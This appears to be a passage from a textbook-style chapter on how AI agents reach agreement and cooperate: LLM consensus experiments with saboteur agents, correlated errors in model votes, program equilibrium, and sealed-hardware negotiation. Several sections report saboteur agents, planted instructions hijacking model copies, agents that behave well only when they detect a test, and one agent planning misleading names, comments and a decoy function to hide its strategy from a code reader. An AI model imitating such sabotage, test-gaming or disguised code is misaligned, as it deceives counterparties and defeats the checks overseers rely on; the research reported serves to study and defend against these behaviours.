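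Loyal generals need to agree, reach a decision and follow a loyal commander's order, but they can easily meet some of these requirements by giving up another. Generals who always retreat will agree and decide at once, but they will ignore a loyal commander's order to attack. Generals can also avoid disagreement by never deciding. A saboteur can therefore try to split the group, steer it to a bad decision or keep it from deciding at all.

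### Language models that try to agree on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of language models can reach agreement without being given a procedure. Each honest agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, but no agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent announced a number with a short public explanation, saw the others' announcements, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a valid agreement if all the honest agents then had the same number and one of them had started with it.

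The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, small models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games with groups of four, eight or sixteen agents and no saboteurs.

| Games without saboteurs | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a warning about saboteurs | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |
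| Groups of four | 46.6% |
| Groups of sixteen | 33.3% |

Most of the failures were games that ran out of time. As in the resource game, compatible goals alone did not guarantee success.

The warning told agents that the network might contain saboteurs, although there were none. It lowered the larger model's success rate by 16 percentage points, and games without it took about half as long to reach agreement. If this holds more widely, suspicion caused by a rumour of a saboteur could slow a group down in much the same way as a real saboteur would.

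The size of the effect is uncertain because the two sets of instructions differed in other ways. Berdoz and colleagues describe the second set as leaving out any mention of saboteurs, but the prompt they print states that there are none and tells agents to "trust them!" The experiment therefore compared a warning with a reassurance, and agents told nothing about saboteurs might have done about as well as the reassured ones. The warned agents also had a harder judgment to make before voting to stop. They had to decide whether all the honest agents seemed to agree, without knowing which ones were honest, while the reassured agents only had to check whether all the numbers matched.

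### What the saboteurs did

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four saboteurs to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one saboteur made valid agreement much less common. Nearly all the extra failures were games that ran out of time, and the group rarely stopped on an invalid result.

The experiment doesn't rule out that saboteurs can steer a group to a false result, because these saboteurs had little reason to try. They were told to keep the honest agents from agreeing, and they won if time ran out. They were also told in a further prompt that voting to continue was "usually best". The stopping rule helped them too. With three saboteurs in a group of eleven, or four in a group of twelve, the game could stop without a saboteur's vote only if all eight honest agents voted to stop.

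The honest agents' instructions may have made them hesitate. According to one line, to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", which is impossible if a saboteur refuses. According to others, only the honest agents had to match. An agent that took the first line literally would have waited for the saboteur until time ran out.

The test was easier than the Byzantine generals problem in one respect, because the software sent each saboteur's messages to everyone, so saboteurs could not tell different agents different things. All the agents saw the same list of numbers and could have agreed by following a simple rule. Without saboteurs, every agent could adopt the lowest number announced in the first round and vote to stop in the second. With saboteurs, this rule would still produce agreement, but a saboteur could make the whole group settle on 0 by announcing it. Taking the middle number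 on the list avoids this, because if most agents are honest, the middle number always lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

No rule could guarantee the study's full standard of validity, though. When all the starting numbers are different, a saboteur can announce any number as its own, and the other agents can't tell that the group shouldn't choose it.

The experiment therefore shows that these models did not reliably find or follow a simple rule, even though any of them could have suggested one in its public explanation. It doesn't show that agreement among AI agents is inherently difficult. It is also weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The jump from 16 to 67 per cent between the two Qwen models suggests that success depends heavily on ability.

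### Dropping the extremes

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a fixed rule in a similar game. If there may be f saboteurs, software removes the f highest and f lowest numbers from the list before each honest agent sees it. Suppose five honest agents announce 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26, and two saboteurs both announce 50. The average is about 31, higher than any honest number. After the software removes two numbers from each end, the agents see only 23, 25 and 26. A number above all the honest ones could survive only if f other numbers were at least as high, which would require f + 1 saboteurs.

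Anand and Pappas used 15 honest copies of Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and told some saboteurs to push the numbers up and others down. Without the filter, groups often failed to agree, even with few enough saboteurs that the classical bound guarantees a working procedure exists. More rounds did not reliably help. With the filter, groups agreed in nearly every trial.

In practice, a group rarely knows how many saboteurs it has, so Anand and Pappas also tested a filter that assumed six saboteurs and removed the six highest and six lowest numbers. The table shows results from ten trials per setting.

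| Actual saboteurs | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The top row shows that the filter did more than block saboteurs. With 15 honest agents and no saboteurs, it hid 12 of the 15 numbers and left three from the middle. Much of its benefit may have come from making coordination easier by giving the agents fewer numbers to choose from.

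The saboteurs didn't know about the filter and announced extreme numbers, which are what it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur could evade it by announcing numbers within the range of the honest agents' numbers. Their definition of success required only that the honest agents end with the same number, wherever it came from.

### Agreeing on an answer is different from being right

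The number in these games had no correct value, so any shared choice would do. But the retailer wants to know how well the heater actually sold. If the manufacturer's agent gave the same false sales figure to four of the retailer's agents, the generals' procedure would work as designed, and all four would agree on the false figure. Similarly, Lamport and colleagues wrote in 1982 that if a sensor gives meaningless readings, their procedure can guarantee only that all the processors use the same reading.

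Agents can also make a wrong decision when nobody lies to them. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that reviews a request to let an account change a live computer system instead of only reading it. Every reviewer checks the same evidence, follows the voting rules and signs a single vote. Enough of them approve the request for it to pass, but the change breaks a security boundary.

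He and Yu prove that no rule based only on counting signed votes can guarantee a correct decision if there is no limit on the voters' errors. Voters could cast the same votes on a safe request as on a dangerous one, and the rule would give the same decision for both. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) gives experimental evidence of the problem. In its experiments, groups of small models talked to each other and confidently agreed on false claims.

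### Scoring answers without a leader

Some systems for group decisions choose a leader to propose an answer, which the others accept or reject. A saboteur that becomes leader can waste a round. Even an honest leader can get a mediocre answer accepted, because members with worse answers will vote for it.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a system without a leader. Worker agents all answer the question at the same time, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as factual and logical errors. The system combines each answer's scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate. It then selects the answer with the best combined score.

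DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a system in which a leader's answer needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one in which it needs a simple majority. But they didn't run full versions of those systems and instead assumed that each leader's answer was only just good enough to win the vote, so a typical leader might well do better. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many saboteurs there were, while the leader-based systems slowed down with each additional saboteur. That comparison also assumed the worst case, in which saboteurs became leaders one after another.

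In one example with eight honest evaluators, Jo and Park added saboteurs that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to everything else. The system still chose a correct answer with six saboteurs but picked the bad one with seven, even though honest evaluators were in the majority. This is probably because the seven saboteurs gave identical scores while the honest evaluators differed. The geometric median can fall on a tight cluster even when it is slightly smaller than a scattered majority.

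The bad answers were also easy to recognise, because Jo and Park made them by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random. A careful saboteur would make plausible mistakes instead. The evaluators had trouble even with honest answers, and in the same example they ranked a wrong answer above several correct ones.

### Who decides how much an agent's word should count?

Another approach gives more weight to more confident agents. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes measuring each agent's confidence by asking it or by reading signals inside its model. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, point out that a saboteur can claim to be certain. Readings from inside a model may be harder to fake, but a firm is unlikely to let outsiders inspect its agent.

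In Lee and colleagues' alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent scores the answers it receives. It first answers the question itself and rates its own answer from 0 to 1. It then rates the other agents' answers and discards the lowest of those that score below its own, up to a fixed limit. It uses the remaining answers to revise its own. For example, with a limit of three, an agent that rates its own answer 0.8 and the others 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 discards the last three.

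Lee and colleagues tested both methods in groups of seven, with saboteurs that gave a weaker model's answers and claimed complete confidence. The agents exchanged answers for six rounds. The table shows how often the majority of honest agents reached the correct answer. The ranges cover different patterns of connections between agents.

| Questions | Honest agents | Saboteurs | Senders report confidence | Receivers score answers |
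|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 4 GPT-4o mini, 2 GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| Common sense | 4 GPT-5, 2 GPT-4o | 1 | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 4 Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2 Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0% | 77–83% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT-25) | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

The gap is huge, but false confidence is also the attack that the older method handles worst. A better comparison is with agents that ignore the group. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every HMMT question correctly before talking and 93 per cent correctly afterwards. The stronger agents in the AIME test also lost 5 to 10 percentage points by talking. Receiver-side scoring limited the harm saboteurs did to strong agents but brought those agents little benefit. Weaker agents had more to gain. In another test, a very small Qwen model improved from 42–44 per cent to 55–60 per cent.

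The method works only if the receiver can recognise a good answer. Lee and colleagues note that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. A saboteur could also manipulate the receiver with a persuasive false argument or hidden instructions to award a high score, but Lee and colleagues tested neither. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) studies part of this problem by training a saboteur inside the group and testing it against such defences.

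### When honest agents make the same mistake

All these designs assume that most members are right, or at least that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of seven agents has a 10 per cent chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, independently of the others. The chance that a majority, at least four, are wrong is only about 0.3 per cent. If the seven are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single agent.

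Copies usually vary a little, so their mistakes overlap only partly. He and Yu prove that adding copies can't reduce the risk of a wrong majority vote below the chance of a mistake that all of them share. If 5 per cent of questions mislead every copy, the vote will be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time, whether there are seven copies or 7,000. An attacker can exploit this, because a planted instruction that takes over one copy may well take over the rest. A group that seemed to have no traitors could suddenly consist entirely of them.

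Engineers faced this problem long before language models. One way to make software reliable is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. This method assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* and found that versions written separately could still fail together.

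Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A firm that builds its group from the best models available may therefore be choosing those most likely to make the same mistakes.

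In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. When several different models judged a fixed set of 12 candidate answers, their agreement identified correct answers better than a single model judge did. The researchers attribute this to differences in the models' errors. The kind of question may also matter. A legal question with four options may have one wrong answer that all the models tend to pick, whereas a hard calculation can go wrong in so many ways that two models rarely reach the same wrong number.

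When honest agents make the same mistake, the group can also tolerate fewer saboteurs. Suppose ten agents review a claim, up to three may be saboteurs, and approval takes seven votes. If three saboteurs support a false claim, it passes when four of the seven honest agents make the same mistake. Requiring nine votes would raise that number to six, but then the saboteurs could block any true claim by refusing to approve it. Even with a seven-vote requirement, they can block a true claim if one honest agent also fails to approve it. For this reason, He and Yu estimate separately how many honest agents might approve something false and how many might fail to approve something true.

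They also show that a group needs something besides its votes to establish that a claim is true. This could be a test that software can run, a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a well-founded limit on how many members will err together. In the heater case, genuine till records from other shops would give the retailer better evidence than the votes of seven agents that had all read the same sales pitch.

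## Agents that read each other's source code

Till records can prove how a heater sold last winter, but no record can prove what the manufacturer's agent will do next month. The agent's source code might, because if the agent follows a fixed program, the rule that will decide its next move already exists, and another agent could read it beforehand.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent must decide whether to keep a production line free, and the retailer's agent must decide whether to pay for advertising. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and nobody enforces any agreement between them. An agent cooperates if it does its share and defects if it leaves the effort to the other firm. Each cell of the table gives the manufacturer's payoff first, then the retailer's.

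| | Retailer cooperates | Retailer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Manufacturer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like Susan and Roberto's joint project, so in theory both firms defect and get 1.

Now each firm submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither firm could gain by changing only its own program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and its formal treatment to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium, but there are now others in which both firms cooperate, because a program can base its move on how the other program will decide.

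### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both firms submit it, each gets 3. If one firm submits anything else, the other's program defects and the firm that switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This program doesn't need to analyze the code it reads, and nobody can exploit it, because the only program it cooperates with will cooperate in return. But a single extra space spoils the match. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. If the manufacturer and the retailer each wrote their own version, the two versions would defect against each other. The firms would first have to agree on an exact text, perhaps one published by a trade association.

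### Cooperating on proof

A more flexible program, which Barasz and colleagues call FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version that gives up after checking every proof of up to k characters. No opponent can exploit either version as long as the rules of proof never prove anything false.

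When two such programs meet, both cooperate, provided that k is large enough. This result is not obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95 per cent guessed that the searches for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

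*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the reason using Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a proof system can prove that a statement S is true whenever S is provable, then by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Let S be "both agents cooperate". If S had a short enough proof, both agents would find it and cooperate, which would make S true. Anyone can prove this from the agents' code, so S is provable, and the agents find the proof and cooperate.

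This sounds like a trick, but the argument behind the theorem is short:

1. Let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ is provable, both agents cooperate." Logicians have a standard way to build sentences that refer to themselves like this.
2. Suppose Ψ is provable. The agents can then also prove that it is provable, by checking the proof. Together with Ψ, this gives them a proof that both agents cooperate.
3. Each agent cooperates when it finds such a proof. So if Ψ is provable, both agents cooperate.
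4. The conclusion of step 3 is Ψ itself, so the steps so far amount to a proof of Ψ. Ψ is therefore provable, and both agents cooperate.

Each of these programs already has the other's source code, so they don't depend on messages that could go missing, as the two generals do in the coordinated attack problem. One finite proof replaces the endless chain of acknowledgements the generals would need.

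Rules that look friendlier can do worse. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. If two of these meet and k is large, both defect and get 1 each, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate". When such a program meets one that demands proof of cooperation, the first cooperates and the second defects, so the first gets 0. Critch and colleagues had left this last result as a conjecture, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

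Programs that search for proofs can cooperate even if their code differs or is written in different programming languages. They can also allow for randomness. If each program cooperates 95 per cent of the time once it has proved that the other will do so at least that often, both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time. Barasz and colleagues also describe a harsher variant, PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone, so an honest firm that submitted such a program would lose to it.

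Searching every string of up to k characters for a proof takes far too long in practice. Critch and colleagues point out that the agents could try a ready-made proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. A firm that wanted cooperation would therefore have good reason to write simple code and attach the proof. If its code were too complicated, other agents would defect against it even if it meant to cooperate.

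### Simulating the other program

Instead of proving what the other program will do, an agent could run it and copy the result. Two agents that did this would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

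When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another, but every run has a probability ε of cooperating without starting a simulation, so the chain eventually ends in cooperation. Each earlier run copies the move it simulated, so both programs always cooperate. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

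A program that always defects gets 5 when the simulating program cooperates outright and 1 the rest of the time. On average it earns

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

A program that always cooperates gets 3, while one that always defects gets 1 + 4ε. Constant defection does worse if ε is below one half. At ε = 0.05, it gets only 1.2.

A program can gain more by defecting occasionally than by always defecting. If ε is 0.4, constant defection earns 2.6, but a program that defects at random one time in five earns 3.016, slightly more than an honest one. This works because the simulation is a separate run, which often shows cooperation when the real run defects. With these payoffs, ε must be no more than one third to make every rate of defection unprofitable. A small ε also reduces the honest side's losses, since that side gets 0 instead of 1 whenever it cooperates outright with a defector.

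*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that the method works poorly with more than two players. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, each run would start an average of 1.9 new runs, so the number of runs could grow without end.

The manufacturer might choose a program that simulates, and the retailer might choose one that looks for proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that these two designs can cooperate, so the firms don't have to agree on a method in advance.

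These programs work without information about what the other side wants, which is an advantage over deposits and penalties. A program that demands proof of cooperation is as safe against a saboteur as against a greedy rival. The saboteur can still defect and leave both firms with 1 instead of 3, but it can't trick the other firm into cooperating alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that the same power to commit also makes threats and harmful cooperation easier. For example, two manufacturers could use such programs to keep their prices high.

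### Revealing a secret on condition

Reading each other's source code can also help agents deal with the hidden price limits that cause haggling to fail. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies programs that reveal private information only if the other program meets certain conditions. The manufacturer's program could read the retailer's and reveal its floor only if the retailer's program will reveal its own limit and then trade halfway between the two. If the manufacturer's floor is $60 and the retailer's limit is $90, they would trade at $75.

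DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under suitable conditions, agents with this ability can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. These agents can hide their information but can't fake it, so the result is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which covers bargainers that can misstate their limits.

Some agents would still rather haggle than reveal their limits. In the double auction described earlier, a buyer with a limit of 1 expects to gain 0.28 in the straight-line equilibrium, but only 0.25 if both sides reveal their limits and split the difference. It would agree to disclosure only if refusing would leave it worse off, for example because the seller's program wouldn't trade with a buyer that kept its limit secret.

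A price limit is also hard to prove. A program can show which floor its owner gave it, but not that the owner would have refused less. The manufacturer could give its agent a floor of $70 even if it would accept less, and the agent would then disclose a misleading figure. Conditional disclosure is better suited to information that the owner can't choose, such as other shops' till records.

### Language models as authors and readers

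*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. In the reading test, models read the code of each of 239 existing strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. Replacing the names in the code with random strings lowered this only to 84.2 per cent, so the model wasn't just relying on the names. Reasoning step by step raised a small Mistral model's accuracy from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

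Current models would probably do better, but the task was easier than spotting a hidden adversary because nobody had written these strategies to fool a reader. A program could also pass by cooperating with a trusting opponent for ten rounds, even if it was written to defect in the eleventh.

In the writing test, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi-K2 played ten matches in each of ten runs. Before each match, each agent read its opponent's previous program, described a new strategy in words and turned it into Python code. During the match, each program also received the opponent's current code. One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

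Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told one group of agents only to maximise their score. They told a second group to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving anyone, and a third to consider misleading the opponent, including through the code itself. GPT-4o then classified the programs the agents wrote. Agents in the third group tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they wrote a significant number of feints, meaning programs designed mainly to mislead.

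The deceptive agents didn't score much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to them. The researchers also used the scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

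An agent may write its code to mislead an opponent that reads it, as one deceptive agent intended to do in the Coin Game. It had noticed that its opponent always followed the same greedy rule, and it planned to predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. To hide this ability, it would reuse the opponent's own helper functions so that the code looked "harmless and familiar", give the prediction routine a vague name, add a comment about a "slightly improved greedy heuristic" and include a decoy function that resembled a simple decision rule.

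The disguise was poor because the finished program had the vague names but neither the comment nor the decoy, and anyone who traced its main loop could see the prediction. A more capable model could probably carry out the same plan properly, and a reader that judged code by its names and comments would then miss the prediction.

The experiment is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because in a ten-round match programs can reward and punish each other by responding to earlier moves, as tit for tat does, without reading any code. The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. A comparison with games in which the code was hidden would have shown how much reading the code affected the results.

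The same doubt applies to a smaller test, in which two copies of DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. The programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves over ten matches of 20 rounds. Much of this cooperation could have come from the instructions, which also suggested that the programs start cooperatively and fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat. The test therefore doesn't establish that accepting similar programs avoids the fragility of requiring exact copies.

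### Strategies written in plain English

If a language model has to interpret the code anyway, agents could publish their strategies in ordinary language instead. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tried this with nine strategies, each written as a short text. In each round, one player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all, and the other player has no say. Every strategy played both roles against every other strategy, and also played against itself. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' texts in each round and decided what the dictator's strategy required.

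Glass valued an amount x at ln(1 + x), so the first few units matter most. As a result, receiving a share adds about five times as much value as giving one takes away. The table shows six of the nine strategies.

| Strategy | What it does as dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares if the other would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Shares with cooperators unless they are too generous to others | 59.0 |
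| Chivalry | Treats others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | Shares with strategies that return cooperation | 56.3 |
| Generous | Always shares | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always takes | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because the others could read its text, and only Generous shared with it. The ranking depends on which strategies take part, but it shows how conditional cooperation can succeed even in a single encounter when agents can read each other's text.

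Two Mirrors present the same puzzle as two FairBots, since sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule. Löb's theorem settles the matter for FairBot, but for Mirror a model has to choose. Claude chose sharing because it took the strategy to be cooperative in spirit. Other models mostly interpreted the texts the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78. A firm would still want to know what happens in the few cases where its partner's model interprets a clause differently.

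Agents that understood each other's strategies didn't always cooperate. The coalition and Chivalry are both meant to reward cooperation, and they read each other correctly, but they took from each other every time. The coalition punishes agents that are generous to everyone, including defectors, while Chivalry punishes any agent that would take from such an agent.

Judging a text by its tone is also risky. Another of the nine strategies shared with any text that seemed kind or cooperative, including the coalition's, and the coalition took everything when the roles were reversed. A hidden adversary could write a much kinder-sounding text than the coalition's, or plant instructions in it for the model that reads it. In Glass's game, at least, the adversary would have to act as its text said, because the judge carried out each published text. Glass acknowledges that the results would change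 if agents misrepresented their strategies.

### Seeing only part of a program

Competing firms will rarely show each other their agents' full source code, so Duclaux and colleagues studied agents that have only clues about the program they face. Each agent receives a list of programs the other might be running, with a probability for each. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level, α. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the other program is one it would cooperate with and a 30 per cent chance that it is one that always defects, an agent with α = 0.6 cooperates and one with α = 0.8 defects.

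The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the other program that the clues remove. They used eight programs, including constant cooperators and defectors and the two that search for proofs. At a caution level of 0.8 and transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. When transparency was 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

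Less cautious agents needed much less transparency to cooperate. At α = 0.5, cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 if the clues were about how programs behave, and 0.07 if they were about the text of the code. Agents that demanded certainty needed full transparency. A partial view can therefore support cooperation if both sides accept some risk, but an agent that accepts this risk can be exploited, unlike one that has proof.

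These thresholds come from a fixed list of programs, and an adversary could write a new one that resembles a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the clues are useless and the stable outcomes are the same as in the original game, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma both sides defect.

The theorem applies to the common practice of vetting software by running it on test cases. The manufacturer's agent might behave perfectly in every trial negotiation the retailer sets up. But if it can tell a trial from a real deal, the retailer learns nothing from those results about how it will behave in the real negotiation over the heaters.

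### Whether the code is the agent

All three designs assume that the program a firm shows is the program it runs. If the manufacturer could publish a cooperative program and run another, the published code would be cheap talk, even if the proofs about it were rigorous. Sealed hardware, discussed next, can provide evidence of which program is running.

An agent that reads another's code must also understand it, and no general method can work out what every possible program will do. A proof-based agent stays safe by defecting whenever it finds no proof, but it then misses deals with honest agents whose code is too complicated to analyze. Simpler kinds of analysis have a poor record. Glass recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored it and played at random.

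Agents built on language models are harder to read than any of those entries. A short program's text contains its decision rule, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can reliably read its plans from them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* warns that it may be difficult or even impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

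Checking whether two agents are copies of each other doesn't solve this problem, because they can run the same model and behave quite differently if their owners gave them different instructions. If the check covers the instructions too, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent will never match, because one is told to buy and the other to sell.

Simulation looks more promising because the retailer could run the manufacturer's agent without understanding its weights. But the manufacturer would have to hand over the model and its confidential instructions, probably including its price floor. The agent must also be unable to tell that the simulated negotiation isn't real. And an agent that passes this test can still read planted instructions later and start working for someone else.

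A more practical arrangement would let the language model negotiate but leave the final action to a short program that both firms can read and check. For example, the retailer's agent could negotiate freely, while a few lines of code release the payment once the warehouse records a delivery by 1 October. Neither firm's model could bypass that condition through persuasion. But the code would check only for delivery, so it would still pay for 8,000 broken heaters that arrived on time.

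## Negotiation inside sealed hardware

Code that releases a payment on delivery protects the retailer only if it is the code actually running. Sealed hardware can provide evidence that it is. The hardware can also keep what the agents inside it tell each other from getting out, which matters most when the thing for sale is information.

Suppose an engineer has found a way to make heating elements at half the usual cost and wants to sell the method to a manufacturer. The manufacturer won't pay until it knows the method, but once it does, it can use the method without paying. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes this problem. A buyer can't value information before having it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost." Patents and non-disclosure agreements help, but the engineer still has to notice the misuse and prove it.

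### Why the inventor reveals nothing

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) model the problem as a simple game in *NDAI*. The method is worth ω, between 0 and $1 million, if the manufacturer uses it, and only the engineer knows ω. Without the manufacturer, the engineer could earn a fraction α of ω. The engineer reveals a part of the method worth d, and the manufacturer then either pays a price P or takes that part for nothing.

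| Manufacturer's choice | Engineer gets | Manufacturer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | P + α(ω − d) | d − P |
| Take without paying | α(ω − d) | d |

The manufacturer saves P by not paying, whatever the engineer has revealed. The engineer foresees this and expects to get α(ω − d), which is largest when d is zero. So the engineer reveals nothing and earns αω alone. If the method is worth $800,000 and α is one half, the engineer gets $400,000 and the other $400,000 is lost. A promise to pay wouldn't help, because the manufacturer would gain by breaking it once the engineer believed it.

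### How the hardware seals a program

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how the chip maker AMD's version works. Two firms could use one as follows:

1. They agree on a program and calculate its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the program.
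2. A computer loads the program into an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the computer's operator never receives. The operator can stop the program but can't read its memory or secretly change it.
3. The processor takes its own fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs a report containing it. This is the attestation. The signing key comes from secrets fused into the chip at the factory, and the maker's certificates let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
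4. Each firm checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. The report also contains a random number that the firm has just supplied, so an old report won't pass, and a fingerprint of the program's encryption key. The firm can then encrypt its secrets so that only the attested program can read them.
5. The program runs and sends out only what its code allows.

The condition for releasing anything in the last step is written in the program, because the hardware has no built-in test for whether the firms have reached a deal. Both firms can rely on that condition because they have read the program and know that it is the one running.

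### A deal or nothing

In Stephenson and colleagues' proposal, each side sends an agent into the enclave. The manufacturer gives its agent a budget, and the engineer gives theirs the whole method. The engineer's agent shows the method to the manufacturer's agent, which works out its value, and the two agents bargain over the price. If both accept, the program releases the method to the manufacturer and the payment to the engineer. If either refuses, or time runs out, the program deletes everything. The manufacturer's agent has seen the method by then but has no way to tell its owner about it.

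The agents split the gains by the Nash bargaining solution, the rule that the Diplomacy agents used to choose contracts. The engineer gets αω, the amount available without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. The price is therefore

P = αω + (ω − αω)/2 = ω(1 + α)/2

In the example, the manufacturer pays the engineer $600,000 for a method worth $800,000. Each gains $200,000 compared with working alone. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if the agents make no mistakes and the hardware is secure enough. Holding back part of the method no longer protects the engineer, and it reduces the gain the two can split.

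### When the agent overpays

Real agents will sometimes misjudge the price. Stephenson and colleagues suppose that the buyer's agent misses the right price by a random amount, up to E in either direction. The seller's agent refuses any offer that is too low, so half of all deals fail, and the buyer overpays in the rest. A budget limits the damage. Let s be the seller's share of the value, (1 + α)/2, and let the budget equal s, the right price for the best possible invention. In millions of dollars, and for errors no larger than s, the buyer's expected gain works out as

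(1 − s − E)/4 + E²/(12s)

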